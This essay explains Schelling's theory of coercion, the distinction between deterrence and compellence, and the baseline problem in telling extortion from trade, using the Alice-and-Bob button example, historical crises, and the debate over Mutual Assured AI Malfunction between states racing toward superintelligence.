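# Compellence, Deterrence and the Baseline Problem in Defining AI Extortion

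## Coercion and the structure of a threat

Coercion means influencing someone's choice by threatening harm that the person can avoid by complying. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint coerces its owner, and a government that promises to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons is trying to coerce the would-be invader. Much of the vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy during the Cold War. He divided coercive threats into deterrence, which aims to keep someone from acting, and compellence, which aims to make someone act. A working definition of extortion is demanding a concession by threatening harm that would be pointless if nothing could influence the victim's choice.

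Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have borrowed these terms. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in a research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems, counts threats that are carried out among the ways cooperation could fail catastrophically. An obvious remedy is to build agents that refuse to give in to extortion, but such agents would still have to trade and bargain, and a demand backed by a threat can look very much like a hard bargain.

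### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling separates two uses of force. The first is brute force, which a strong enough country can use to take what it wants and hold what it has. Its success depends on the enemy's strength, not the enemy's wishes, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. The second is to hurt people. Hurting them gains nothing directly. Unless the motive is revenge or sport, its value lies in what the victims will do to avoid more of it, so it has to work through their decisions.

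Thomas Schelling illustrates the difference between brute force and threats with an example from unarmed combat. A few blows can disable a man, but they won't get him to jail. A hold that hurts when he resists and eases when he complies gives him a reason to walk there himself. Brute force can accomplish only what doesn't require the victim's cooperation, whereas a threat can in principle get him to do anything he is able to do.

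The same means can be used to restrain people physically or to coerce them. A state that uses prison to confine criminals succeeds by locking up as many as it can, while a state that uses it to frighten people out of crime succeeds when it has to lock up very few. Threats generally work best when the harm is not carried out. A kidnapper who collects the ransom and returns the hostage unharmed has still used violence successfully.

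Schelling sets several conditions for coercion. The victim has to expect the harm and understand which conduct will bring it on. He also needs some assurance, perhaps unspoken, that complying will spare him, because a man who will die whatever he does has no reason to comply. Finally, the two sides' interests cannot be wholly opposed. If the coercer wanted the victim's pain more than anything the victim could do for him, he would simply inflict it. Coercion can work when the victim's pain is worth little to the coercer and the victim would rather give in than suffer it.

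### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann, who writes on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), gives an example with all these features in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value money in direct proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

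| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Alice could move Bob's money into her own account, she could take it by brute force, without his agreement. But the button only destroys his money, and she has to pay to press it, so she can gain only if Bob decides to send her money.

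At best, Bob ends up as well off as he would have been if Alice had said nothing.

### Why the bare threat fails

Alice first decides whether to threaten Bob. Bob then decides whether to pay, and if he refuses, Alice decides whether to carry out the threat. Game theorists solve such a game backwards. They work out what Alice would do if Bob refused, use that to work out whether Bob would pay, and use that in turn to work out whether Alice would make the threat.

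If Bob refuses, Alice makes the last decision. She ends with $9,500 if she presses the button and $10,000 if she does not. Pressing costs her $500 and cannot get her the $1,000 Bob has already refused to pay, so she does not press. Bob can predict this. He would have $9,000 if he paid and $10,000 if he refused, so he refuses. Alice can therefore expect $10,000 whether or not she threatens him, and she would not make the threat if it took any effort.

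A threat is credible when the target has reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out, and Alice's target has no such reason. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) distinguished a class of threats by the threatener's lack of incentive to carry them out, either before the event or after. They differ from a warning such as "I will fight if you attack me", which may only report what the speaker would want to do anyway.

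Alice's threat would pass an older and looser test of rational play, the Nash equilibrium, in which each player has a plan and none could do better by changing only their own. Suppose Alice plans to threaten Bob and to press if he refuses, while Bob plans to pay if she threatens. Given Alice's plan, Bob gets $9,000 by paying and nothing by refusing. Given Bob's plan, Alice gets $11,000 and never has to press. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, even though Alice would not press if Bob refused.

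Subgame perfection closes this gap. It requires each player's plan to make sense from every point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. The remainder of the game from such a point is called a "subgame". After a refusal, the subgame is Alice's choice between $9,500 and $10,000, which rules out a plan to take $9,500. The German economist Reinhard Selten developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which Selten shared with Nash and John Harsanyi, Mäler said that it excludes empty threats and promises, meaning those a player would have no interest in honouring when the time came. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces Harsanyi and Selten's interest in such games partly to Schelling's questions about how people bind themselves.

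### What commitment changes

Commitment means binding oneself in advance to an action that one might otherwise not want to take when the time comes. Suppose Alice can wire the button to a timer that will press it at noon unless $1,000 has arrived, that nobody can switch the timer off, and that Bob can see all this. Alice then has no decision left to make after Bob's. Bob will have $9,000 if he pays and $0 if he refuses, so he pays. Alice expects this and sets the timer, because doing so leaves her with $11,000 instead of $10,000. Bob loses $1,000 even though the button is never pressed.

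The table of payoffs has not changed, yet Alice has gained by giving up a choice. Schelling built his theory of bargaining on this paradox. She wants to be bound because making the threat can get her the money, while carrying it out cannot, and if the threat works she never has to carry it out. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, makes the same point by contrasting threats with promises. A threat is a burden to its maker only when it fails, whereas a promise is a burden only when it succeeds.

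A timer is the extreme case. Alice could instead sign a contract with a third party that makes her forfeit $600 if Bob refuses and she doesn't press. After a refusal, she would have $9,400 if she held back and $9,500 if she pressed, so she would press. Any forfeit above $500 would have the same effect. Schelling saw that such contracts are weak because the other side may find the third party and buy a release. Bob could pay the third party a small sum to cancel the contract, and Alice's threat would be empty again.

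In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, first given as a lecture in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to make a threat plausible: making an irrevocable commitment, setting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, and seeming or being irrational. An Alice who will deal with many Bobs has a further reason to carry out her threat, since doing so would make her next one more believable.

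People may not even need a device. In the draft paper *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) ran laboratory games in which one player could take a larger share of some money and the other could then punish her at his own expense. In one version, the first player either settles for $7 and leaves the second $13, or grabs $17 and leaves him $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or destroy the whole sum. Backward induction predicts that the first player will grab and the second will accept, whether or not they talk beforehand. In the experiment, however, threats sent as ordinary messages deterred grabbing and led to more of the costly punishment. *Credible Threats* attributes this to anger, which in its model grows with the gap between what a player expected and the best he can still get. The subjects were defending themselves against a grab and Alice is not, but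 the formula would still apply to her. If she had fully counted on the $1,000, a refusal would leave her $1,000 short of what she expected, and she might press out of spite.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to machines. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that AI systems may be able to inspect one another and build elaborate commitment devices, which would make threats easier to believe. It also notes that they lack the signs of anger that people evolved.

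Bob can use commitment as well. If he has visibly bound himself to refuse before Alice sets her timer, she gets $9,500 if she sets it and $10,000 if she doesn't, so she leaves him alone. But his commitment is harder to secure than hers. Once Alice is bound, paying leaves Bob $9,000 better off than refusing, so he would have to pledge a forfeit of more than $9,000 to make refusal the better choice. Timing matters too because, as Schelling remarked, the moment to show obstinacy is before the other side commits, and being out of town does no good when a committed threat arrives. If both bind themselves without knowing that the other has done so, the button goes off, leaving Alice with $9,500 and Bob with nothing.

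In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers the limiting case in which each agent can read the other's source code. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but he argues it is just as plausible that the target foresees a commitment to punish and gives in. He finds no obvious solution, and no clear answer on whether better prediction helps the threatener or the target.

The size of the stakes affects all this in a way that the sources dispute. Baumann's rule of thumb in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* is that extortion works well only if it meets three conditions:

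- the threatener stands to gain more than she risks (here $1,000 against $500);
- giving in costs the target less than he would lose by going on to suffer the threat (here $1,000 against a further $9,000);
- the threat hurts the target more than the threatener (here $10,000 against $500).

He thinks Alice's threat would lack credibility if the button destroyed all of her money along with Bob's. Schelling denied that a threatened act must hurt the target more than the person making the threat, and gave the example of threatening to smash an old car with a new one. Slantchev also rejects the requirement. With perfect commitment, the arithmetic supports them, because Bob would still prefer $9,000 to nothing and Alice would still collect. Her own losses matter when the threat might fail, for example because Bob might refuse regardless. If Alice is committed to pressing the button, she comes out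 ahead on average only if the chance of refusal is below two in three, or below one in eleven if pressing would cost her $10,000.

### Telling a threat from a trade

A bound Alice can make Bob pay, but if Bob, or an agent acting for him, refused every demand that comes with an "or else", he would also turn away ordinary sellers, who make demands and attach consequences too. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes the owner of a first edition of *On Liberty* who sets an exorbitant price for it. In a sense, the owner demands money and threatens to withhold the book. Suppose the book is worth $1,500 to Bob and the price is $1,000. If Bob refuses all demands, he forgoes a gain of $500, and he will forgo similar gains for as long as he keeps to this rule.

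The opposite rule, paying whenever paying beats the stated alternative, is worse, because Bob would pay Alice and then anyone else with a button. Nine such demands would leave him with $1,000. Baumann points out that a reputation for giving in to extortion invites more extortion, while a reputation for striking bargains invites more trade. Bob therefore needs to tell extortion from trade before he answers.

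Bob cannot distinguish extortion from trade by comparing the outcome if he accepts with the outcome if he refuses, because accepting is better for him in both cases. Baumann observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, since Alice is in effect selling Bob her restraint and both do better from the sale than if she presses the button. Bob therefore needs a baseline, a third state of affairs against which to judge whether a proposal improves or worsens the target's position.

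Suppose the baseline is what Bob would have if Alice had never approached him, which is $10,000 and no book. Refusing to buy the book leaves him at that baseline, and buying it leaves him better off, so the seller has made an offer. Refusing Alice's demand takes him from $10,000 to nothing, so she has made a threat. If the baseline is instead a world in which the button will go off at noon anyway, Alice is offering to save Bob's $10,000 for a $1,000 fee, which would leave him better off. Her words and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so whether she has made a threat or an offer depends on which baseline is right.

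## Deterrence and compellence

Alice wants Bob to send her money, which he isn't already doing. *Coercion Theory*, Biddle's introduction for military practitioners, gives the contrasting case of a householder who puts up a burglar alarm sign because he wants burglars to keep leaving the house alone. Both threats rely on fear of the consequences, but Schelling thought they worked differently enough to need separate names. His distinction also faces the baseline problem, because telling a demand for action from a demand for inaction requires a view of what the target is already doing.

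### Who has to move first

In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that English had an established word, "deterrence", for threats meant to stop someone from acting, but none for threats meant to make someone act. "Coercion" covered both, "intimidation" was not tied to any particular behaviour, and the adjective for "compulsion", "compulsive", means something else. The political scientist J. David Singer had paired "dissuasion" with "persuasion", but a "persuasive" threat sounds like a convincing one, whatever its aim. Schelling settled on "compellence" as the best he could do. He connected the lack of a word with American policy, whose announced aim had usually been to contain adversaries rather than push them back.

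The two kinds of threat differ in timing and in who has to take the initiative. A state can deter by digging in or laying a minefield, after which nothing more happens unless the other side advances. To compel, it usually has to start something that will stop, or become harmless, only if the other side responds. Schelling illustrates this with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters others from using it, because they would have to cause any collision. Making the parked car move is harder, because another driver has to pick up so much speed that she can no longer stop, while leaving the parked driver enough time to start his engine and get out of the way.

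This affects how much harm a threatener can usefully threaten. A trip-wire can be rigged to destroy far more than it protects, because it never goes off if the threat works. A threat to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is less convincing, because nobody believes it until the bomb is in the air, when it is too late to prevent the damage. A compeller therefore often starts with a smaller harm and keeps it up. Biddle writes that a deterrer punishes *if* the adversary acts, while a compeller usually punishes *until* the adversary acts. The compeller must therefore be able to withstand the strain of applying pressure for as long as it takes to work.

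Alice's timer avoids this difficulty. It comes close to Schelling's ideal compellent action, which does little harm if the target complies and great harm if he doesn't. Whoever starts such an action cannot call it off, but the target's compliance stops it automatically. Schelling found it hard to think of significant international events that fit this description, because states can rarely bind themselves so completely.

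### Deadlines and assurances

A deterrent threat needs no deadline. "If you cross this line, we shoot" can stand for decades, and whoever makes it hopes it will. A compellent threat needs a deadline because the target could otherwise put off acting indefinitely. If Alice gives Bob five minutes, he may not be able to transfer the money in time, and if she gives him five years, he has no reason to pay now. The deadline also has to suit the demand. For example, a state cannot usefully tie a six-week bombing campaign to six months of good behaviour by its enemy.

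A compeller also has to explain how much is enough. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" leaves open how far. The problem is worse when the compeller demands a result instead of a particular action. If a donor tells a government to eliminate corruption, the government may try and fail, or succeed by luck, and the two may never agree on whether it complied.

A compeller also finds it harder than a deterrer to assure the target that complying will spare him. In deterrence, most of this assurance comes from experience, since each day that the target stays back and nobody shoots confirms it. A target of compellence has no such record when he decides whether to comply. If Bob pays by noon, he has no evidence that Alice won't set the timer again at one o'clock. Schelling described the same worry about an army that demands a retreat of one mile and may then demand another, and he remarked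 that ordinary blackmailers find these assurances troublesome.

The design of the threat can help or hurt here. If payment stops the timer automatically, Bob at least knows that paying will save his money today. If Alice has kept an off switch, he may hold out, hoping she will use it. If only Alice can stop the timer, she can take the $1,000 and then think of something else she wants. Where compliance takes a long time, a compeller may demand a pledge that makes compliance easier to enforce. Schelling cites a British account of bombing the villages of rebellious tribes, in which the terms for ending the campaign included a fine and human hostages.

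### Observing success

When deterrence works, nothing happens, and there may be many reasons why. Schelling thought nobody could be sure that NATO had deterred the Soviet Union from conquering Western Europe, since Soviet leaders said they had never intended to. If a threat is in place before the target has considered the forbidden act, the target may never have decided to refrain. Biddle points out that this uncertainty lets a deterred enemy save face.

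Successful compellence is much easier to see than successful deterrence. A government that withdraws its troops shortly after an ultimatum cannot easily claim that it was about to leave anyway. Its compliance may look like submission, which gives it a reason to resist even a demand it could otherwise accept. Schelling therefore saw some use in vague or private demands, which are less embarrassing to obey, though harder to understand.

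### Stopping, undoing and doing something new

The examples in this literature involve three kinds of demand. The first is to stop doing something. In 1956, as Biddle recounts, President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel end their military operations against Egypt. The second is to undo something already done. In June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley, a province in northern Italy that France intended to annex. President Truman told the French leader, Charles de Gaulle, that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and Schelling reports that the message worked. The third is to do something new, such as pay tribute, reform a civil service or send Alice $1,000.

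A demand to stop has the most in common with deterrence. Schelling wrote that a threat to "deter continuance" of an activity has only some of the character of a compellent threat. Like other compellent threats, it requires the target to change its behaviour by some date, and the threatener may have to begin the punishment without waiting for further provocation. But it is often obvious how much to demand, such as no more flights at all. A demand to undo something can also have an obvious limit, which is a return to the position before the act. A demand for something new, the usual form of extortion, often has no such limit. Alice could as easily have asked for $2,000.

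Later strategists differ on where deterrence ends and compellence begins. Alexander Downes, whom Biddle quotes with approval, counts a threat to make someone stop an action already begun as compellence, without Schelling's qualification. Biddle also quotes Karl Mueller, who defines deterrence as causing someone not to do something because they expect to be worse off if they do it. Because this definition doesn't mention whether the person has already started, taken literally it would count a threat that ends an activity as deterrence. The two definitions would therefore classify Eisenhower's threat differently.

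### Rewording the demand

Every demand to act can be restated as a demand not to persist:

| Demand | As a demand to act | As a demand not to persist |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End your operations in Egypt | Do not go on fighting in Egypt |
| Undo | Withdraw from the valley | Do not go on occupying the valley |
| Do something new | Send me $1,000 by noon | Do not go on keeping that $1,000 after noon |

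A deterrent demand can also be reworded to sound compellent, as when "do not invade" becomes "keep your army at home". If the distinction depended on wording, a threatener could choose whichever label sounded better.

Schelling's account has an answer to this, because it relies on who has to move. Suppose both sides carry on as they are. At the edge of a minefield, nothing happens. In the case of Alice and Bob, Bob keeps his money, and Alice has to start the timer if she wants anything to change. She still has to start it even if Bob's behaviour is called "persisting in keeping $1,000". This test settles most ordinary cases.

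It does, however, depend on what "carrying on" means, which can be understood in more than one way. Singer's classification, which Schelling describes in a footnote, separates what the target is doing now from what he would probably do without threats or offers. If an army is in its barracks with orders to march tomorrow, a threat that keeps it there preserves its present conduct but changes its expected conduct. Every threat that makes a difference changes what the target would otherwise have done, so if the status quo meant the expected course of events, all successful deterrence would count as compellence. The two remain distinct only if the status quo means present conduct, or some earlier state of affairs that people agree to treat as the reference point.

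Present conduct is an awkward standard because an earlier threat may have produced it. Suppose Alice makes Bob pay her $1,000 a month out of his salary. Her first demand is clearly compellent. After a year of payments, she only has to say "don't stop", and she need do nothing as long as the money arrives. If we judge by present conduct, she is now deterring him from a change, although the button and the monthly loss are the same as before. Schelling would probably not have accepted this new label, since he lists tribute paid over an extended period among the things a compeller may demand. But to reject it, we have to consider the time before Alice first threatened Bob, not just what he is doing now.

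People can disagree about how far back to look for the baseline. Biddle uses the Gulf War to show both kinds of coercion. In 1990 the United States sent troops to the Middle East to deter Iraq from entering Saudi Arabia, and in January 1991 it bombed Iraq largely to compel it to leave Kuwait, which Iraq had held for more than five months. The bombing can be described as an attempt to change the existing situation, if the baseline is January 1991, or to restore an earlier one, if the baseline is July 1990, before the invasion.

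### Threats during a conflict

Schelling conceded part of this in *The Art of Commitment*, where he wrote that the difference between deterrence and compellence may disappear once an engagement starts. When two armies are fighting over territory, the side that used to hold it and the side that wants it may use much the same methods, and both may be trying to force the other to act. In Korea, American troops were often on the defensive in the North and on the offensive in the South, at least in the local tactical sense. Schelling thought there could still be legal and moral reasons to remember who had held the ground before. The old boundary also has a practical use, because it lets everyone see what the defender wants, whereas an aggressor's demands may have no obvious end.

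Schelling's terms overlap when an army resists an invasion it cannot defeat, hoping to inflict enough losses that the invader gives up. He called this "active" or "dynamic" deterrence, even though the invader has already begun and the aim is to make him stop. It can work only against an act that takes time to complete. An effort to stop an unfinished act can therefore be called compellence or deterrence, depending on whether one emphasises that the aggressor has started or that he hasn't yet succeeded.

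Biddle nevertheless keeps the distinction because she wants military planners to understand the logic of what they are doing. She complains that a draft of official American doctrine used "compellence" for what Schelling called brute force. There is a good case for keeping the distinction, even though the boundary may depend on a choice of status quo, because a planner still has to know who must act next, by what date, and why the target should believe that giving in will end the pressure.

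### The proposal to sabotage AI projects

These questions arise in a proposal for managing competition between states over superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states could deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A state that controlled superintelligence might dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone, so rivals would have reason to intervene in either case. The proposed arrangement is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side holds back because the other could still destroy it in return.

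The threatened measures form an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage, such as degrading a model's training or making chips fail more often. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical strikes on the same targets. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default situation and needs no treaty, because any state seeking an AI monopoly must expect rivals to disable its project before it nears completion. To make the situation more stable, they propose clarifying the ladder, building data centres away from cities, avoiding fortifications that might alarm a rival, and introducing inspections.

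*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the whole arrangement as deterrence. The term fits when the threat persuades a government not to start a superintelligence project it is considering. But the paper also says that several such projects are already under way. A running project advances unless someone interferes, so the rival has to make the next move, and a demand to halt the project is compellence.

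The proposal is easier to defend as deterrence if the forbidden act is narrower than running an AI project. Its main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. A laboratory that trains models in the ordinary way has not begun a recursion, so a threat against beginning one would still count as deterrence. This defence requires that the beginning of a recursion be recognisable. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that progress towards automated research is gradual and that an advance in general programming ability is also likely to be an advance in AI research. A state could approach a recursion in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that the recursion might then move too quickly for anyone to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence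 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises a related objection, that rivals may not be able to see how far a project has got.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to several critics. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. The United States has indicated that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. This argument is a reasonable defence of deterrent threats, but it is less helpful for compellent ones, where, as Biddle observes, precision can matter greatly. A government told to halt something has to know what to halt, whereas it can avoid crossing a vague line by keeping well clear of it.

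### Whether halting is worth it

The timing of the threat also affects whether the target has any reason to comply. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, in a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, objected that a state that stops its AI programme ends up essentially as badly off as one whose programme is sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. If so, the threat does not meet Schelling's condition that the victim would rather give in than suffer the harm.

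A simplified calculation shows when the objection applies. Suppose a project costs $100 billion, all spent at the start, and would be worth $300 billion if completed, but rivals have an 80% chance of wrecking it. Before the project begins, the state expects a return of $60 billion for its $100 billion, so the rivals' threat deters it from starting. Once the money is spent, stopping returns nothing and continuing is still worth $60 billion on average, so the same threat does not make the state stop.

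The result changes if halting saves something that sabotage would destroy. If the state could use the intact data centres for ordinary AI services worth $70 billion, it would do better to halt. It would also do better to halt if continuing exposed it to enough harm outside the project. MIRI's critique suggests that the threat may depend on this outside harm. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. He says that in the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he admits are a limited sample, the United States and China sabotaged each other's work and both kept going. If he is right, the threat would have to rely on the upper end of the ladder, with a much greater risk of war.

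In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state's rivals could take increasingly severe measures to communicate their discomfort, and the state would have to protect its project with money it could otherwise spend on research. They still call this deterrence, but pressure that increases as long as the other side continues is what Biddle means by punishing *until*.

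Another part of the plan is compellent on almost any reading. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand transparency from their rivals, including inspections. A rival would have to do something new to comply, such as opening a data centre to foreign inspectors. MIRI finds the argument circular, because the threatener needs to know when a rival has crossed the red line and may be unable to find out without the inspections it is demanding. The threatener could target unrelated assets instead, but Abecassis expects states to resist "this sort of blackmail". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also discuss threats meant to halt a project or extract information about it, and warn that American politicians might portray a settlement with China as giving in to blackmail. Neither critique uses the word "compellence",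 nor does Hendrycks and Khoja's reply.

Some of the proposed sabotage may not be coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish MAIM from nuclear retaliation by describing it as preemption, in which a state disrupts a project because it appears to be an imminent threat. A successful attack disrupts the project whatever the target wants, which makes it brute force in Schelling's sense. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summary combines coercion and brute force when it refers to sabotage that would "deter or disrupt" a project. The difference matters most for covert attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough for sabotage to be mistaken for ordinary faults. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, a general fear of sabotage could still deter a government, even if it never learned who was responsible, but a government that mistakes an attack for a software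 bug won't understand it as a demand to stop.

### Competing views of the status quo

This disagreement rests on two different ideas of what is normal. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people currently regard training AI systems as legitimate and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. They argue that for MAIM to hold, people would have to start seeing the largest training runs or data centres as acts of war. On the present view, a state that threatens another for training AI is demanding a change to normal behaviour.

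Hendrycks and Khoja take the existing balance of power as their baseline. Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the bid for total dominance is what would overturn the existing order. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and say that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. If the status quo is the present distribution of power, even a project that has been running for years can count as an attempt to upset it, and threatening that project can count as deterrence. This is a claim about which state of affairs deserves protection, and Schelling's test of who has to move next cannot settle it. Under that test, the saboteur still has to act first.

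The state with the AI project can also use the language of deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller considers how to prevent attacks on AI projects through defences that would make an attack likely to fail, threats to retaliate, and inducements that would make peace more attractive. Wildeford and Delaney mention that the United States could commit itself to massive retaliation for any sabotage. Each government could say that it was only deterring the other, one by threatening sabotage if the project continued and the other by threatening retaliation if sabotage occurred. Until sabotage begins, the second claim fits Schelling's definition better, because the project's owner is asking the rival only to keep refraining from it.

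Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build on that advantage in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They suggest deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the systems on which AI development depends more resilient, without disrupting American progress. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it less likely to succeed, and it does not require a rival to shut down a project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience and combines it with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Under mutual restraint, governments would still have to limit what they build, but each would have the other's restraint as a reason to accept.

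## Whether compelling is harder than deterring

Most strategists expect deterrence to succeed more easily than compellence, which is partly why they care which label fits a threat. If they are right, threats of sabotage should be better at preventing an AI project than at shutting down one already running.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects four explanations for why compelling is expected to be harder than deterring. Schelling argued that a compeller has to make the first move, which makes the threat harder to believe. The political scientist Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat, unlike giving in to a deterrent one, invites further demands. Robert Art, another political scientist, stressed the humiliation of obeying in public. The fourth explanation, from psychology, is that people resist losing what they have more strongly than they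 pursue gains.

Biddle quotes Alexander Downes on humiliation. Downes's view is that coercers underestimate how much targets care about their reputations. Coercers could compensate targets for the damage to their reputations with a smaller demand or a side payment, but they tend to offer too little.

### The fear of further demands

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses a model to show how the prospect of a second demand can make a target more willing to resist. Suppose a state holds territory worth 100 and a coercer demands part of it. If the state refuses, they fight a war that each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes all the territory. War reduces the coercer's payoff by 20. It reduces the target's payoff by 10 if the target is tough and by 30 if it is weak, and the coercer does not know which type it faces.

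A weak target expects 20 from war (50 minus 30), so it will give up as much as 80 to avoid one. A tough target expects 40 and will give up no more than 60. A second dispute, over another territory, may follow. Both sides currently value it at half as much as the first because it is distant and may never happen. If the weak target concedes 80 now, it reveals its weakness and will face the same demand again. If it fights, the coercer will think it is tough and ask for only 60 next time. The prospect of a smaller second demand makes fighting more attractive, so the most the weak target will concede in the first dispute falls from 80 to 70.

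The same reasoning could apply to a state that obeys a deterrent threat, since backing down also reveals a fear of war. Posen's argument therefore also depends on the assumption that a deterrer who gets its way has nothing more to ask for.

A compeller can try to remove the fear by promising to stop, but strength makes that promise harder to believe. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) presented Americans with a hypothetical confrontation in which China made a demand of the United States, and varied China's power and past behaviour. Respondents were less confident that China would show restraint after an American concession if China was powerful, and more confident if it had a record of restraint. The record's effect was nearly twice as large as that of power.

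### Loss aversion and the reference point

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, gives no general reason for compellence to be harder than deterrence. A valley worth 100 to a state is worth 100 whether its army is already there or waiting to enter. *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* points out that, under this theory, compellence can be harder only if some outside factor, such as credibility, differs systematically between compellence and deterrence.

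Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Zamir (2012) describes the related endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value things more when they already own them.

Suppose losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, an estimate usually credited to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 work and used here only for illustration. A state that regards the valley as its own would feel giving it up as a loss of 225, so it will give way only to a threat that feels at least as bad, whereas a state that sees the valley as a possible gain forgoes only 100 by staying out.

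The threatened punishment is a loss too, so it also weighs 2.25 times its material size. In material terms, the state that regards the valley as its own will give way to a punishment of 100, and the state that sees it as a possible gain will give way to one of about 44. What the army has to do makes no difference to these figures:

| Demand | How the target sees the valley | Felt cost of complying | Material punishment needed |
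|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a valley it has long held | Its own | 225 | 100 |
| Leave a valley it has just seized | A gain it has not yet got used to | 100 | About 44 |
| Stay out of a valley it covets | A possible gain | 100 | About 44 |
| Stay out of a valley it recently lost | Its own | 225 | 100 |

The calculation assumes that the target weighs the valley and the punishment separately. If the target first subtracted the punishment from the value of the valley, a punishment sure to be carried out would have to be 100 in every row, and the asymmetry would disappear.

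The last row describes a real dispute. In the 1950s the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan, and a well-known study by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett classed such threats as deterrence. In a critique that Sechser quotes, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein objected that this classification adopted the American view of the status quo. From Beijing's point of view, the threats were meant to make China accept an unnatural division of its country. If Chinese leaders already counted Taiwan as theirs, loss aversion would have made them hard to deter.

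*Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* comes closest to comparing the two kinds of threat directly. Drawing on experimental findings, it concludes that deterrence takes less effort than expected utility theory predicts and compellence takes more. As the stakes and the threatened costs grow, the relative effort needed for deterrence falls substantially, while the effort needed for compellence falls only slightly.

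In the table, however, removing a long-settled army takes a punishment of 100, the same as under expected utility theory. Another part of prospect theory may explain why compellence could require a larger punishment. People often gamble to avoid a certain loss, and a target that refuses to hand something over avoids a certain loss by risking a punishment that may never come. This explanation infers how governments respond from how individuals choose. The laboratory threats that Dufwenberg and colleagues studied do not help compare compellence with deterrence, because they were all meant to prevent a grab.

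Loss aversion can affect the coercer as well. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examined 100 trade disputes that the United States began under Section 301, a law that allows it to retaliate against foreign trade practices. American policymakers held out longer when they were trying to avoid a loss than when they wanted a new gain. In these disputes the United States is normally the compeller, since it asks another government to change its practices. The finding therefore suggests that some compellers are more resolved than others, and that one who believes he is recovering a loss may hold out as long as a deterrer would.

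### Sechser's record of compellent threats

Sechser found that scholars had studied deterrence far more than compellence, and that the most widely used collections of international crises did not separate the two. His dataset contains 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change to the status quo, and backed the demand with a threat of military force.

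Sechser's dataset has strict rules for inclusion. In 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars call this compellence because Washington had already approved the advance, but Sechser leaves it out because American forces had not yet crossed. He also omits vague demands, threats made during a war, and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. He keeps bluffs and demands that may have been pretexts for war, because identifying them would require hindsight. He does not require a deadline, and reports that compellent threats rarely state one, which is in tension with Schelling's claim that they need one.

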